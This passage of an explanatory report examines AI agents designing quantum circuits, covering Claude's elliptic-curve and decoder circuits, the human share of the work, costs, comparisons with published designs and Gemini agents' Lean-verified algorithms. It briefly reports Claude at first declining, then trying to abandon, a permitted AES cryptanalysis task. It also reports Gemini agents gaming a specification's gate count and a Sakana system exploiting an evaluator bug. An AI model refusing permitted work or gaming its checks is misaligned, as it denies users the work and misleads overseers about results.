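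Khattar and colleagues also mention Berlekamp–Massey as an efficient classical decoder, but they built their circuits around Euclid's algorithm. They had good reason to, since an improved quantum version of Euclid's algorithm is also useful for other problems, including the discrete logarithm, whereas Claude had to optimize only the decoder.

The new part is therefore the reversible implementation, which includes how the circuit arranges the rounds, clears its intermediate values and stores the rare exception. An expert in both coding theory and quantum circuits could probably have found it, given enough time to write and test the alternatives. The case for originality is stronger for the inversion circuit, because the known algorithm was of little use until Claude had a formula for undoing its steps.

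## How much of the work was autonomous, and how long it took

Claude came up with the branch-recovery formula and chose the new decoding algorithm, but people had decided that an inversion circuit and a decoder were worth searching for. Anthropic describes Claude as "working largely on its own". That fairly describes the search, but people did most of the work before and after it.

### Who did which job

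| Job | Who did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the eight tasks | People | Anthropic says the team gave Claude the tasks |
| Writing specifications and evaluators | People | Anthropic says the team supplied both |
| Setting the score and failure budget | People | Both belong to the rules that the evaluator applies |
| Proposing designs | Claude | Gu and colleagues, Antipov and Anthropic agree |
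| Debugging | Claude | The evaluator returned errors to Claude, and Antipov reports no human help in ordinary rounds |
| Widening the search | Both | Claude explored several approaches, and Antipov and 林 report occasional human requests |
| Deciding when to stop | Probably people | Whoever starts a search normally sets its time or budget limit |
| Proving the recovery formula | Claude | Antipov reports that Claude wrote the proof in Lean |
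| Comparing with the literature | Probably people | The four authors present the comparison as their own |
| Writing the paper | Probably people | Four people signed it |

The evidence for the last two rows is weak. Authorship shows who takes responsibility for a text, but Claude may have helped find earlier designs or draft paragraphs. The team supplied the evaluator, but a model may have written some of its code.

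The work people did had a large effect on the results. For example, people decided that a circuit could sometimes fail, and Claude worked out how to use the 0.02% failure budget to stop divsteps after 533 steps. Choosing the tasks also took judgement, because a good task needs a reference function, a test that an ordinary computer can run, and a published design with room for improvement.

If Claude had written both the circuit and the evaluator, one misunderstanding could have put the same mistake in both, and the circuit would have passed. Having Claude write the evaluator would therefore have made the project more autonomous but the results less trustworthy.

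### Requests to search more widely

Antipov writes that nobody intervened during ordinary rounds, though the researchers set the starting conditions and sometimes asked for a wider search. For the elliptic-curve task, 林 likewise reports an initial briefing and occasional requests to explore more broadly. The researchers could leave each round alone and still add a sentence to the instructions for later rounds, so "no human intervention" is accurate for an ordinary round but not for the whole elliptic-curve search.

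How much of the solution a request supplies depends on its wording. "Try a different architecture" leaves the whole problem to the model. "Try divsteps" supplies the choice of algorithm, and "try working out the branch from the later values" supplies most of the discovery. The requests that Antipov and 林 describe are of the first kind.

Even a request with no technical content can make a new architecture much more likely. In the earlier example, four lines of search each had a 95% chance of picking the familiar architecture, so the chance that at least one would try something else was only 19%. If a request to think more broadly lowered the 95% to 80%, that chance would rise to 59%.

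A person who asks for new ideas after a day of tiny improvements also contributes a judgment that the current design is nearly exhausted, which is hard to see from inside a session that is still improving it. A request made to a single session has no effect after that session ends unless it leads to a design worth keeping, while one added to the shared instructions affects every later session.

Researchers on a separate project published the wording of their messages, which shows what such messages can do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The full cipher, AES-128, scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how strong it is.

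At first, Claude wouldn't engage with the problem and reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions, telling them to look for new ideas, and soon had some for the 6-round version. The researcher next asked why it wasn't working on 7 rounds.

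Over the following three days, the researchers sent Claude only three substantive messages. They first told it to look for new attacks, because it was still trying simple ones. When it wanted to switch to another cipher, they replied, "no we don't want to change the targets". In the third message, they repeated that they were "not looking for low hanging fruit". Three days after that, Claude found the main idea behind an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

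None of these messages contained any cryptography, and the mathematical idea was Claude's. But the researcher chose the 7-round target, and the project would probably have failed without their persistence, because the first run produced no result and Claude later tried to abandon the target. Anthropic calls this discovery almost entirely autonomous, which is true of the mathematics but less so of the decisions about what to work on and when to give up.

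The same could apply to the elliptic-curve search, though the people giving the instructions had different expertise. The researchers on the AES project were not experts in cryptography, so they could hardly have given technical hints. Gu and his co-authors are quantum physicists, and an expert can give a hint unintentionally, for instance by asking for alternatives only when the model is working on an approach the expert considers hopeless. Judging whether this happened requires the exact messages and when the researchers sent them.

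A program could also send some of these requests, such as asking for a different architecture whenever the best score has improved by less than 1% in 20 rounds. Other agents can help too, as they did in a second project that Anthropic describes, an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK. One agent rejected the key idea too early as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack was effective. The human operator mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

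To measure how much the requests contributed to the circuit search, researchers could run the search several times each with no requests, with automatic requests, and with requests from a person watching, using the same model time in each case. If the automatic requests worked as well as the person's, the human contribution during the search would have been easy to replace.

### What took 53 hours

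林 reports that Claude spent about 53 hours on the elliptic-curve point-addition task, where it found the new inversion circuit. "Under three days" is therefore correct for this task, but not for all eight circuits. Antipov gives no times for the other seven, and the tasks differ too much in size to estimate a total by multiplying 53 hours by eight. Claude ran the 403 million simulations in Antipov's account for the decoder, so they aren't part of the 53 hours.

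Antipov describes the 53 hours as the time spent searching for a solution. That excludes the time people spent on the specification and evaluator, which had to exist before the search could begin, and the time spent checking the results and writing the paper. The figure may or may not include the Lean proof.

Failed runs could change the time estimate more. If a run has a one-in-three chance of finding the new architecture, a team would need three 53-hour runs on average, or about 159 hours, to get one success. A researcher planning a similar project needs that total, while someone interested in how quickly the model can make a discovery may care more about the 53 hours of the successful run.

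The 53 hours also appear to be elapsed time. The search followed several lines at once, so the model did more than 53 hours of work. Four sessions running throughout, for instance, would have done 212 hours of work. The difference can be large, as in the AES project, where Claude produced several hundred million tokens (short pieces of text) in about three days. Even 300 million tokens in three days is roughly 1,200 per second, much faster than a single session normally writes, so many sessions must have been running at the same time.

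If testing a point-addition circuit on 100,000 inputs takes five minutes, one line of search could run at most 636 complete tests in the 53 hours that elapsed, even if Claude spent no time thinking between them. A search for large circuits therefore can't rely on millions of attempts the way FunSearch did, so each attempt has to be much better.

### What a search like this might cost

Antipov doesn't report the number of model calls, the number of runs or the computing cost. The closest guide is the two cryptography projects, which Anthropic estimates each cost about $100,000 in model use at the prices it charges outside customers. Finding, developing and verifying the HAWK attack took about 60 hours, and the AES attack used about a billion output tokens.

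If the elliptic-curve search used its model as heavily as the HAWK project did, its 53 hours would have cost about $88,000. This is a rough guess, because the two projects used different models and the cost depends mainly on how many sessions run at once. Over the same number of hours, a search with two sessions could cost a tenth as much as one with twenty. The evaluator probably adds little to the cost, because an ordinary processor can run its tests.

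At $88,000, a search would cost about as much as several months of a researcher's salary, so it would have to save months of work to be worthwhile on cost alone. If it cost $5,000, it would be worth trying on almost any circuit a research group cares about.

### Are 53 hours comparable with years of human work?

The headline of Antipov's article contrasts the 53 hours with the years that scientists had struggled with the problem. This contrast has some support. Kohli and his colleagues at Google DeepMind write that advances in quantum algorithms typically take many years of expert collaboration. No practical circuit for the integer version of divsteps had appeared in the seven years since divsteps was published.

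But those seven years are calendar time, and the few people working on such circuits also had other projects, students and teaching. Two researchers who each spent 15 hours a week on the problem for six months would work about 780 hours in total. That is still much more than 53 hours, but it may be less than the total session time of a search that runs many lines in parallel.

Claude also started with the results of those years, including divsteps. The search began without a finished circuit to copy, but Claude had learned from the literature during training. Comparing its 53 hours with the whole history of the problem gives it credit for other people's work. A human expert starts from the same literature, so the fair comparison is with the time an expert would need from that point.

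Training on the literature can also keep a model from attempting well-studied problems. In the AES project, Claude at first declined to look for a better attack because it had learned that the cipher was well studied. Human experts often avoid famous problems for the same reason. Automated search may have an advantage partly because someone can tell it to spend two days on an idea that an expert wouldn't think worth a month.

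The evaluator also sped up the work, and it would help human designers too. A designer who can test a complete circuit in minutes will try far more ideas than one who has to check each by hand. The open challenge on point addition, which its organizers described in a September 2026 paper, gave all participants a shared evaluator. The organizers call it "open autoresearch", a term for letting AI agents run the experiments. By 14 October, the day before Gu and colleagues' paper came out, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) had reported a point-addition circuit with 893 qubits. Progress that once took years on this problem was therefore already taking weeks, at least where people had a good evaluator and AI agents to use it.

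The comparison should also include the time people spend checking. Claude found and refined the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours in total learning the subject, checking the attack and writing the paper. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key. A cryptographer outside the company argues in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that verification is now the bottleneck in this kind of research.

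The circuit search is closer to the HAWK case. The evaluator checks each candidate in minutes, so people do most of the checking once, when they write the evaluator. They still have to read the Lean theorem statements, look for flaws in the evaluator and find out whether a design is new. The 53 hours don't include any of this work.

An expert in both quantum circuits and number theory, using the same evaluator but no AI model, would probably have needed weeks or months to find the divsteps circuit. That is a guess, and the largest uncertainty is whether the expert would have chosen divsteps at all. The general view was that divsteps was impractical, and an expert who shared it might never have tried. One who already suspected that its branches were recoverable might have found a formula fairly quickly.

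## How the eight results compare with published designs

The eight circuits improve by very different amounts on their baselines, the published designs that Gu and colleagues compared them with.

| Task | What the circuit computes | Reported change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian function | A bell curve such as e^(−x²) | 39-fold improvement |
| Rotation in HHL | The angle that gives a qubit an amplitude proportional to 1/λ | 32-fold improvement |
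| Decoder in DQI | An error pattern, from its syndrome | 12-fold, from about 5.1 million Toffoli gates to 440,000 |
| Point addition, including modular inversion | The sum of two points on an elliptic curve | 17 times fewer Toffoli gates but 12% more qubits |
| Four other tasks | Other subroutines of quantum algorithms | Fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits |

HHL is a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. It divides by numbers λ that depend on the equations, and it does this by rotating a qubit through an angle calculated from 1/λ.

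The figures in the last column don't all measure the same thing. The decoder's 12-fold figure is a reduction in Toffoli gates. If the 39-fold and 32-fold figures refer to the score, they also include savings in qubits. For example, a circuit with 20 times fewer gates and half the qubits has a score 40 times lower.

Each of these results also improves only one part of an algorithm, so the whole algorithm improves by less. For example, if a decoder accounts for 90% of an algorithm's Toffoli gates, a 12-fold reduction brings its share down to 7.5% of the original total. The other 10% is unchanged, so the algorithm's total falls by a factor of about six.

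### Where "17 times fewer gates" comes from

According to Antipov's headline, Claude reduced the resources needed to break cryptography by a factor of 17. His article compares Claude's circuit only with the most compact earlier one, by Luo and colleagues, which has about 70 million Toffoli gates and 838 qubits (*ECDSA.Fail* gives 835). Claude's has 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits, so the factor of 17 is right for the gate counts of these two circuits. The product of gates and qubits is about 16 times smaller for Claude's circuit.

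Luo and colleagues' circuit saves qubits but uses a very large number of gates, so anyone with a few hundred more qubits would choose a different design. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI announced two designs of that larger size but withheld the circuits because they could help an attacker. It instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders confirm that a circuit passed its tests without seeing it. In June, Schrottenloher's *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) described circuits with similar counts, and he released the code. Participants in the open challenge then built on his approach and reached counts well below both his and Google's.

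| Design | Peak qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) | Product (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | about 70 | 58.7 |
| **Claude** | **935** | **4.01** | **3.75** |
| Open challenge, below 1,000 qubits | 980 | 28.8 | 28.3 |
| Open challenge, best score in July | 1,151 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Google, fewer qubits | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 | 3.17 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 | 2.85 |
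| Open challenge, later score | 1,321 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| Google, fewer gates | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 | 2.99 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 | 2.70 |

By the score Claude was told to minimize, its circuit is about 39% worse than Schrottenloher's better one and three times worse than the best in the challenge, though a reader who saw only the headline would probably assume the opposite. Claude's circuit has more than twice as many Toffoli gates as Schrottenloher's 1,446-qubit circuit.

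Claude's circuit does much better among designs with fewer than 1,000 qubits. In July, the challenge's best circuit by gate count in that range had 980 qubits and 28.8 million Toffoli gates. Claude's has fewer qubits and about seven times fewer gates. Seven seems a fairer figure to quote than 17, because Claude's circuit beats the 980-qubit one on both qubits and gates.

The challenge's organizers had noticed that there were few good designs in this range. Their low-gate circuits record and replay the steps of Euclid's algorithm, while their most compact ones use a different inversion method. *ECDSA.Fail* suggests that the gap between the two groups may come from this difference in architecture, and that an undiscovered design could fill it. Claude's version of divsteps is such a design.

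Claude's circuit may not have been the best for long, or at all. Ivezic's 893-qubit circuit was published by the day before Gu and colleagues' paper, and the title of Ivezic's paper describes it as "within Google's bound". If that refers to Google's limits on Toffoli gates, the circuit has at most 2.7 million of them and uses fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than Claude's.

### Differences behind the counts

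The figures in the table weren't all counted in the same way. The challenge's gate counts are averages over test runs, and Google's are upper limits. Schrottenloher leaves out the table lookups that the efficient version of the full algorithm needs, which would add 16 qubits and about 197,000 Toffoli gates. With those lookups, his 1,446-qubit circuit would have a product of about 3.0 billion, still better than Claude's 3.75 billion, which also excludes lookups.

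The choice of prime could matter more. Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, uses a prime just below 2²⁵⁶, which makes it easy to reduce a large number modulo the prime. Schrottenloher also gives counts for circuits that work with any prime. With that change, his 1,446-qubit version needs about 2.8 million Toffoli gates instead of 1.9 million, and the product of qubits and Toffoli gates is 4.1 billion. 林 describes Claude's circuit only as one for a 256-bit prime field, so it's unclear whether it exploits a special prime. If it doesn't, this is the fairer comparison, and Claude's score is about 8% better.

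Schrottenloher estimates that a complete attack would take 28 × (196,608 + A) Toffoli gates, where A is the count for one point addition. If all three circuits could use the same table lookups, the attack would need about 58 million Toffoli gates with his 1,446-qubit circuit, 118 million with Claude's and 2 billion with Luo and colleagues'. At 100,000 Toffoli gates a second, these attacks would take about 10 minutes, 20 minutes and five and a half hours.

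Claude's circuit takes ten minutes longer to run than Schrottenloher's but needs 500 fewer logical qubits. That is a very good trade if the extra qubits are hard to build, but someone who already had them would have no reason to use Claude's circuit.

### Seven tasks or all eight

Anthropic introduces the eight tasks together and writes that Claude found designs that "improve on the best published circuits". Gu and colleagues report lower gate and qubit counts for seven of them. These statements are consistent if "improve" includes finding a better trade-off.

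For seven of the eight tasks, Claude's circuit uses fewer gates and fewer qubits than its baseline. For point addition, it uses more qubits than Luo and colleagues' circuit and more gates than Schrottenloher's, so it doesn't beat either on both measures. It is still an improvement in a weaker sense, because no other circuit in the table has both fewer qubits and fewer gates.

### How strong the baselines were

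A large improvement can mean that the search was very good or that the earlier design was easy to beat. The published design for a subroutine often comes from a paper mainly about something else, and may be years old.

Other results suggest that the baselines for numerical functions were weak. Google DeepMind's agents worked on the arcsine, which appears in algorithms such as HHL for solving linear equations. Kohli and his colleagues report that the best published design had a product of more than 108 million, counting T gates instead of Toffoli gates. Their agents first limited the search, as Claude did, to circuits that a classical computer can check input by input, and reached 415,000, about 260 times lower. The new circuit was also more accurate, with an error of at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for the old one.

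Two teams with different models found very large savings in similar functions within about a month. A likely explanation is that few people had spent much time optimizing these circuits, while the techniques for building them had improved. This is simpler than supposing that both teams happened to find a brilliant new idea for each function.

The point-addition results fit this explanation. Google had a team working on the problem, and the open challenge had more than 100 participants, most of them using AI agents. Claude found a useful design but did not get the best score. Khattar and colleagues say that the challenge roughly halved the Toffoli count. That gain is much smaller than 39-fold, but experts had already worked on the problem for years.

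Updating the old design first is one way to separate the two causes. Kohli and his colleagues did this for their simulations, plotting the original baselines next to "refined" ones that include later improvements from the literature. For an old arithmetic circuit, a person could replace the adders with modern ones and erase temporary ANDs by measurement. If that halved the Toffoli count, a 39-fold improvement would become about 20-fold, which would better measure what the search contributed.

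Someone who needs a Gaussian function on a quantum computer gets the full 39-fold saving, even though the baseline was easy to beat. But an easy baseline inflates the improvement factor, so the factors in the first table are a poor ranking of Claude's achievements. The point-addition circuit has one of the lowest scores relative to its competitors, yet it required more original mathematics than the other design described in detail.

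### Whether old and new circuits had to be equally reliable

For point addition, the old and new circuits have similar error tolerances. Schrottenloher tested his circuits on 10,000 random inputs and Google tested its own on 9,024, and neither found a failure. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the true failure rates are below about 0.03%. The same bound holds for a circuit that just passes Claude's test, with 20 failures in 100,000.

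To save time, Schrottenloher's simulation replaces exact arithmetic circuits, such as adders, with ordinary functions that give the same answers, so it wouldn't detect a misplaced gate inside an adder. Claude's evaluator runs the individual gates, which makes it a more complete check of the circuit.

Khattar and colleagues showed that if a circuit fails on a fraction ε of the inputs in a superposition, weighted as the algorithm uses them, the probability of any later measurement result can change by at most 2√ε. With 28 additions that each fail on 0.02% of inputs, ε is about 0.56% for the whole computation, so the change is at most 15 percentage points. For additions that fail on 0.01%, the limit is about 11 points. Even in these worst cases, the difference in tolerance is too small to change the comparison with Schrottenloher.

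Tolerance matters more for the decoder, where Claude's version fails about once in 10,000 runs. If the earlier decoder handles every error pattern the code can correct, some of the qubit savings come from the easier requirement, and a human designer given the same allowance could also have made the old circuit smaller.

For numerical functions, the equivalent question is whether the designs have the same precision. Going from 30 bits to 20, for example, makes a schoolbook multiplication 2.25 times smaller. A difference in precision could therefore exaggerate an improvement by a factor of two or so, but it is unlikely to explain most of a 39-fold improvement.

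### What lies between these counts and a machine

Anthropic writes that improvements like these could bring practical quantum computers sooner than people expected. Better logical circuits have had that effect before. Schrottenloher notes that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, fell from 20 million in 2021 to one million in 2025. Better logical circuits accounted for a factor of about four, and better ways of running them on hardware accounted for the remaining factor of five.

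The size of the machine also depends on the error correction. The 935 logical qubits in Claude's circuit would take 9,350 physical qubits at 10 physical qubits per logical qubit, and 935,000 at 1,000 per logical qubit. *ECDSA.Fail* cites an estimate that a machine built from neutral atoms, with a very efficient error-correcting code, could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with as few as 10,000 physical qubits, and that with about 26,000 it would take days. Other hardware may need far more qubits but run much faster.

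The counts also leave out the space where the machine prepares the special states that Toffoli gates consume. Suppose this takes the equivalent of 1,000 logical qubits for any circuit. Claude's design then needs 1,935 and Schrottenloher's larger one 2,446, so Claude's saving in space falls from 35% to 21%. The product of space and gates goes from 39% worse for Claude's circuit to 70% worse. A fixed overhead favours designs with fewer gates. If the machine could prepare the states in a small area, the original comparison would be more accurate.

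Errors are another constraint. If Toffoli gates run one after another, an attack with Claude's circuit must keep about 950 logical qubits intact for 118 million steps, which gives roughly 10¹¹ opportunities for a logical qubit to fail. To have a 90% chance of completing the computation without such a failure, the machine would need a logical error rate of about one in a trillion per qubit per step. Kohli and his colleagues expect the first error-corrected machines to perform about a million logical operations, which is fewer than the attack's Toffoli gates alone. The new decoder's 440,000 Toffoli gates are below that number, but the decoder also uses other gates and is only one part of DQI.

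Layout also matters, because two circuits with identical counts can need very different amounts of data movement. On many machines, a gate can act only on neighbouring qubits, so the machine has to move data before it can perform a Toffoli gate on three distant ones. A circuit that constantly reuses its workspace, as Claude's does, may also leave less freedom to run gates in parallel or keep related values close together. Lahiri and Marquardt point out that work optimizing Toffoli and qubit counts on logical qubits has left fault tolerance to later extensions. They suggest that a further automated search could fit a circuit to a particular machine's connections.

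### Outside assessments since October

Researchers outside the project have mostly responded by citing or extending it. Crichigno and Flammia repeat the seven-out-of-eight result and agree that people can trust agents' circuits when a classical computer can verify them. This endorses the approach but doesn't separately check the numbers. In November, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) cited Gu and colleagues and applied language models to circuits for factoring.

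Kohli and his colleagues are more critical of this kind of search. They argue that relying on classical simulation restricts both the range of possible designs and the scale of discovery. For arcsine, they used proofs instead of simulation, which allowed gates that a simulator can't easily check, and the product fell by a further 11%. This is a small gain after a 260-fold one, so circuits like Claude's may not lose much from the restriction, at least for arithmetic functions of this type.

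The best outside comparison for the decoder should come from Google. Khattar and colleagues chose Reed–Solomon decoding for DQI as one of three problems in a public competition with $150,000 in prizes. Their own AI agents had already found significant improvements over the published baselines. They will release those circuits when the competition ends, and are keeping them secret until then to avoid influencing the participants. They have published a hash of each circuit so that any later change can be detected.

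Comparing the published designs with Claude's decoder requires using the same code size and failure allowance and recalculating the scores. Google's score gives qubits more weight, so Google's agents may have accepted extra Toffoli gates that Claude had good reason to avoid.

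## Which other problems suit this kind of search

Google DeepMind's researchers said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve could work on any problem whose solution "can be described as an algorithm, and automatically verified" (quoted in Halfacree, *Google's DeepMind Announces AlphaEvolve, an LLM-Based AI Agent for the Hard Problems*). Many problems that meet this condition still suit the method badly. The October search had three further advantages: its score could improve gradually, a better score usually meant a more useful circuit, and the published designs left room for improvement.

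### What goes wrong without each condition

This kind of search suits problems whose candidates can be written as code, because a model can change code in seconds and the evaluator can run it straight away. A model can write the recipe for a new alloy, but someone has to make the metal before anyone can measure its strength. The code also has to be much shorter than the thing it describes. A circuit with four million Toffoli gates fits in a program that a model can read and edit because the circuit repeats a few operations many times. If the best circuit had no such pattern, its program would be about as long as its list of gates, and a model could hardly revise it.

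When each test is slow, a search has few results to learn from. A laboratory that takes a week to make and measure each alloy gets about 50 results a year. At five minutes per test, one line of the circuit search would get that many in just over four hours.

Noisy checks are nearly as bad. If repeated measurements of the same alloy typically vary by 5%, the laboratory would have to measure the old and new alloys about 200 times each to confirm that the new one is 1% stronger. A gate count has no noise, so the circuit search could keep a design that saved one gate in four million.

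The need for a fast check also rules out most quantum circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* points out that Toffoli and Hadamard gates together are enough for any quantum computation. If the challenge had allowed Hadamard gates everywhere, participants could have submitted circuits that no known classical program can check efficiently.

This kind of search needs a score that improves gradually. A program can instantly check a guess at a 256-bit secret key, but a guess with 255 correct bits fails in the same way as one with none, so the failures don't show which guess to try next. In circuit design, the score improves whenever a new circuit is still correct and uses fewer gates, whether it saves one gate or a thousand.

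A score can also rise without giving people what they want. A bug in the evaluator, like the one Sakana's system exploited, is an extreme case. More often, the score suits some users better than others. The product of gates and qubits is one such score, so the open challenge had a separate track that ranked circuits by qubits alone. A machine with 900 logical qubits couldn't run Claude's 935-qubit circuit, however good its score.

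Finally, a search can't improve on a method that is already the best possible. Finding the largest of n numbers takes at least n − 1 comparisons, because each of the others has to turn out smaller in at least one comparison. Going through the list and keeping the largest number so far uses exactly that many. For most problems nobody has such a proof, so people learn how much room for improvement there was only by searching.

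### Proofs in place of tests

Many quantum algorithms don't suit this kind of search because they can't be checked quickly. A simulation of a molecule may keep thousands of qubits in superposition throughout, so no existing computer can test it. On 23 November, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) announced a way round this in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. Agents running Google's Gemini 4 model wrote quantum programs in Lean, along with proofs of each program's correctness and resource use.

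Kohli and his colleagues explain the method in the full paper. It extends an old technique for ordinary programs. A *Hoare triple* consists of a condition that holds before a program runs, the program, and a condition that should hold afterwards. The proof works backwards from the final condition. If a program adds 1 to x and then doubles it, and x should finish at 10, x must be 5 before the doubling and 4 before the addition.

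In the quantum version, a state can satisfy a condition to a degree between 0 and 1. The state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 satisfies "the qubit is 1" to degree ½, because a measurement gives 1 half the time. Going backwards through a Hadamard gate turns the condition "the qubit is 0" into "the qubit is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2". This step is algebra and doesn't require simulating the circuit, so a proof can handle gates and circuit sizes that a simulator can't.

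To pose a problem, researchers write a Lean file with blanks for the circuit, its number of workspace qubits, its cost, and proofs that the circuit and the cost are correct. The agents fill in the blanks. A separate verifier then compares the result with a frozen copy of the file to check that the agents haven't weakened a theorem, changed a definition or added an assumption. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) describes another library that divides the work this way. A person reads the formal statement of the problem and its definitions, and Lean checks the construction and proof.

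Each researcher ran a team of agents. The teams ranged from a single agent to a hierarchy with specialists in circuit design, error analysis and proof writing. A team could start from the best verified solution in the shared wiki. By default, the wiki accepted a new solution only if it improved on the best one by at least 5%. Every four hours, the teams met in an online forum to discuss unproven ideas.

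Across three simulation problems, an average of 61% of the improvement came from ideas within a team, 15% from other teams' wiki entries and 24% from the forum. The largest single gain in one problem, a 34% cut, began as one team's forum suggestion, which another team refined and proved. A team working alone might have found some of the same ideas later, so this breakdown doesn't measure how much worse the results would have been without sharing.

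### What the Gemini agents found

Four of the five results use the product of qubits and T gates. A Toffoli gate counts as four T gates, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Claude's scores.

| Problem | Earlier product | New product | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290-fold |
| Energy loss of a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold |
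| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold |
| Energies of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold |

The fifth problem was searching an unsorted list for several marked items when the computer can make several queries at once. The agents needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries to find all the items, and up to 1.22 times fewer to find any one. But when the list had only one marked item, or the computer could make only one query at a time, they matched but did not beat the best known method. Researchers have studied those simpler cases since the 1990s, so there was probably little left to improve.

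Kohli and his colleagues note that a recent circuit for the square-root step could reduce the resources the earlier arcsine circuit needs by up to a factor of three. The improvement over that updated version would be about 100-fold.

The fusion result depends on the fact that at most two electrons can share the same point. In one kind of fusion, helium nuclei have to leave enough of their energy in the hydrogen fuel to keep the reaction going. The circuit simulates one such nucleus moving among 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons. It does this in many small steps, and the number of steps is proportional to the total strength of the interactions it must allow for. The earlier circuit allowed for any number of electrons at the same point.

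The agents' circuit uses phases to count the electrons at nearby points. It works in two branches. Each electron at a point multiplies the amplitude by i in one branch and by −i in the other. For n electrons, the average of the two branches is cos(πn/2), whereas the interaction requires 1 − n:

| Electrons at the point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value required | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
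| Value from the circuit | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit is right for up to two electrons and wrong for three or more, a case that never occurs. Because its value always stays between −1 and 1, it doesn't have to allow for the larger interactions that three or more electrons would produce. The final design takes 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step has 1.42 times as many T gates. It also needs 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650.

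The specification permitted this because it required correct behaviour only for physically possible arrangements of electrons. For the light-sensitive molecule, it required correct behaviour for every input, including physically impossible ones, to match the conditions of the earlier design, so the agents couldn't take the same shortcut. Claude's failure budget had a similar effect on divsteps.

The enzyme, cytochrome P450, breaks down most medicines in the human body. The earlier circuit looked up angles in a table. The new one gives each term in the energy formula its own qubit, so it can read the angles with low-overhead gates. An earlier paper had found this approach slightly worse because of the extra qubits and had suggested combining the two. The agents got such a combination to work. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), the number of qubits fell from 481 to 333.

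The enzyme problem also shows that a standard test can lose some of its purpose. Classical computers can now solve this model of the enzyme, but the model leaves out too many electron orbitals to settle the question chemists care about. Kohli and his colleagues expect the circuit improvements to carry over to larger models, where a quantum computer would be more useful.

### When to test and when to prove

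Testing takes much less effort for circuits that a simulator can handle. In the arcsine problem, the agents could check a candidate in seconds, and testing alone brought the product down to 498,168, about 217 times lower than the old circuit's. Most of the improvement came before anyone needed a proof.

Proofs also required more preparation. The team had to build its quantum logic from scratch because Lean's existing tools for verifying programs don't work with quantum conditions. The proof files grew so long that the wiki also accepted solutions with smaller savings if they shortened the Lean code by at least 20%, which kept the files within an agent's context window. Other groups can now reuse the public library, but each new algorithm still needs its own proof.

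A proof covers every permitted input. The arcsine circuit has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of input and starting output, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 36 years. The fusion circuit is too large to simulate even once. The result for parallel search holds for all sufficiently large lists, which no finite number of tests could establish.

A proof can certify a circuit that nobody has written out in full. The circuit for the light-sensitive molecule contains more than three million rotations, and the Lean file proves that suitable angles exist without calculating them. A known method could calculate them in a reasonable time, but nobody has yet done so for a circuit of this size. The angles for the earlier human design haven't been calculated either. Each of Claude's circuits is a complete list of gates, because the evaluator needs a complete list to run.

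Tests deal with rare failures more easily than proofs do. An evaluator can count the failures without anyone knowing which inputs fail or why. A proof needs either a clear description of the inputs it leaves out, such as arrangements with three electrons at one point, or a bound on how many there are.

Combining proof with sampling could work well for divsteps, where such a bound would be hard to prove. Someone could prove that the full circuit is correct for every input that finishes within 533 steps, then estimate from a large sample how many inputs take longer.

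Both methods depend on a correct specification. Some of the Gemini agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates and lowered the count without improving the circuit. Lean accepted their proofs because they proved what the specification stated, so the researchers had to revise it. Proofs do leave less for people to check, since nobody has to worry about sample size or simulator bugs.

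### When the score is an estimate

In chip design, a program can often check exactly what a circuit does but can only estimate how fast the finished chip will be. Google DeepMind (2025) described an early example, in which AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. The new version had to pass tests of correctness before engineers put it into an upcoming chip.

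IBM has used AI agents to redesign a decoder chip for quantum error correction. Its job differs from that of the decoder in DQI: it uses ordinary electronics to identify which errors have occurred from a quantum computer's error checks. Ivezic (2026), in *AI Chip Design*, reports that the agents cut the chip's estimated latency, the delay before it gives an answer, by a factor of 52 at a cost of $26.

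The delay matters because new data keeps arriving. NVIDIA, which makes chips for AI, explains that a decoder that can't keep up builds a backlog, and errors then compound. Suppose a quantum computer produces a set of error checks every microsecond and the decoder takes 1.5 microseconds to process each set. After one second, the decoder is about 333,000 sets behind. Clearing that backlog would take another half second, during which more data would arrive.

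A 52-fold improvement therefore doesn't guarantee that a decoder is fast enough. A decoder that went from 520 microseconds to 10 would still be too slow in this example unless the chip could process many sets at once. According to IBM's *Relay-BP*, researchers had until recently struggled to find any decoder powerful enough to correct a large quantum computer's errors in real time.

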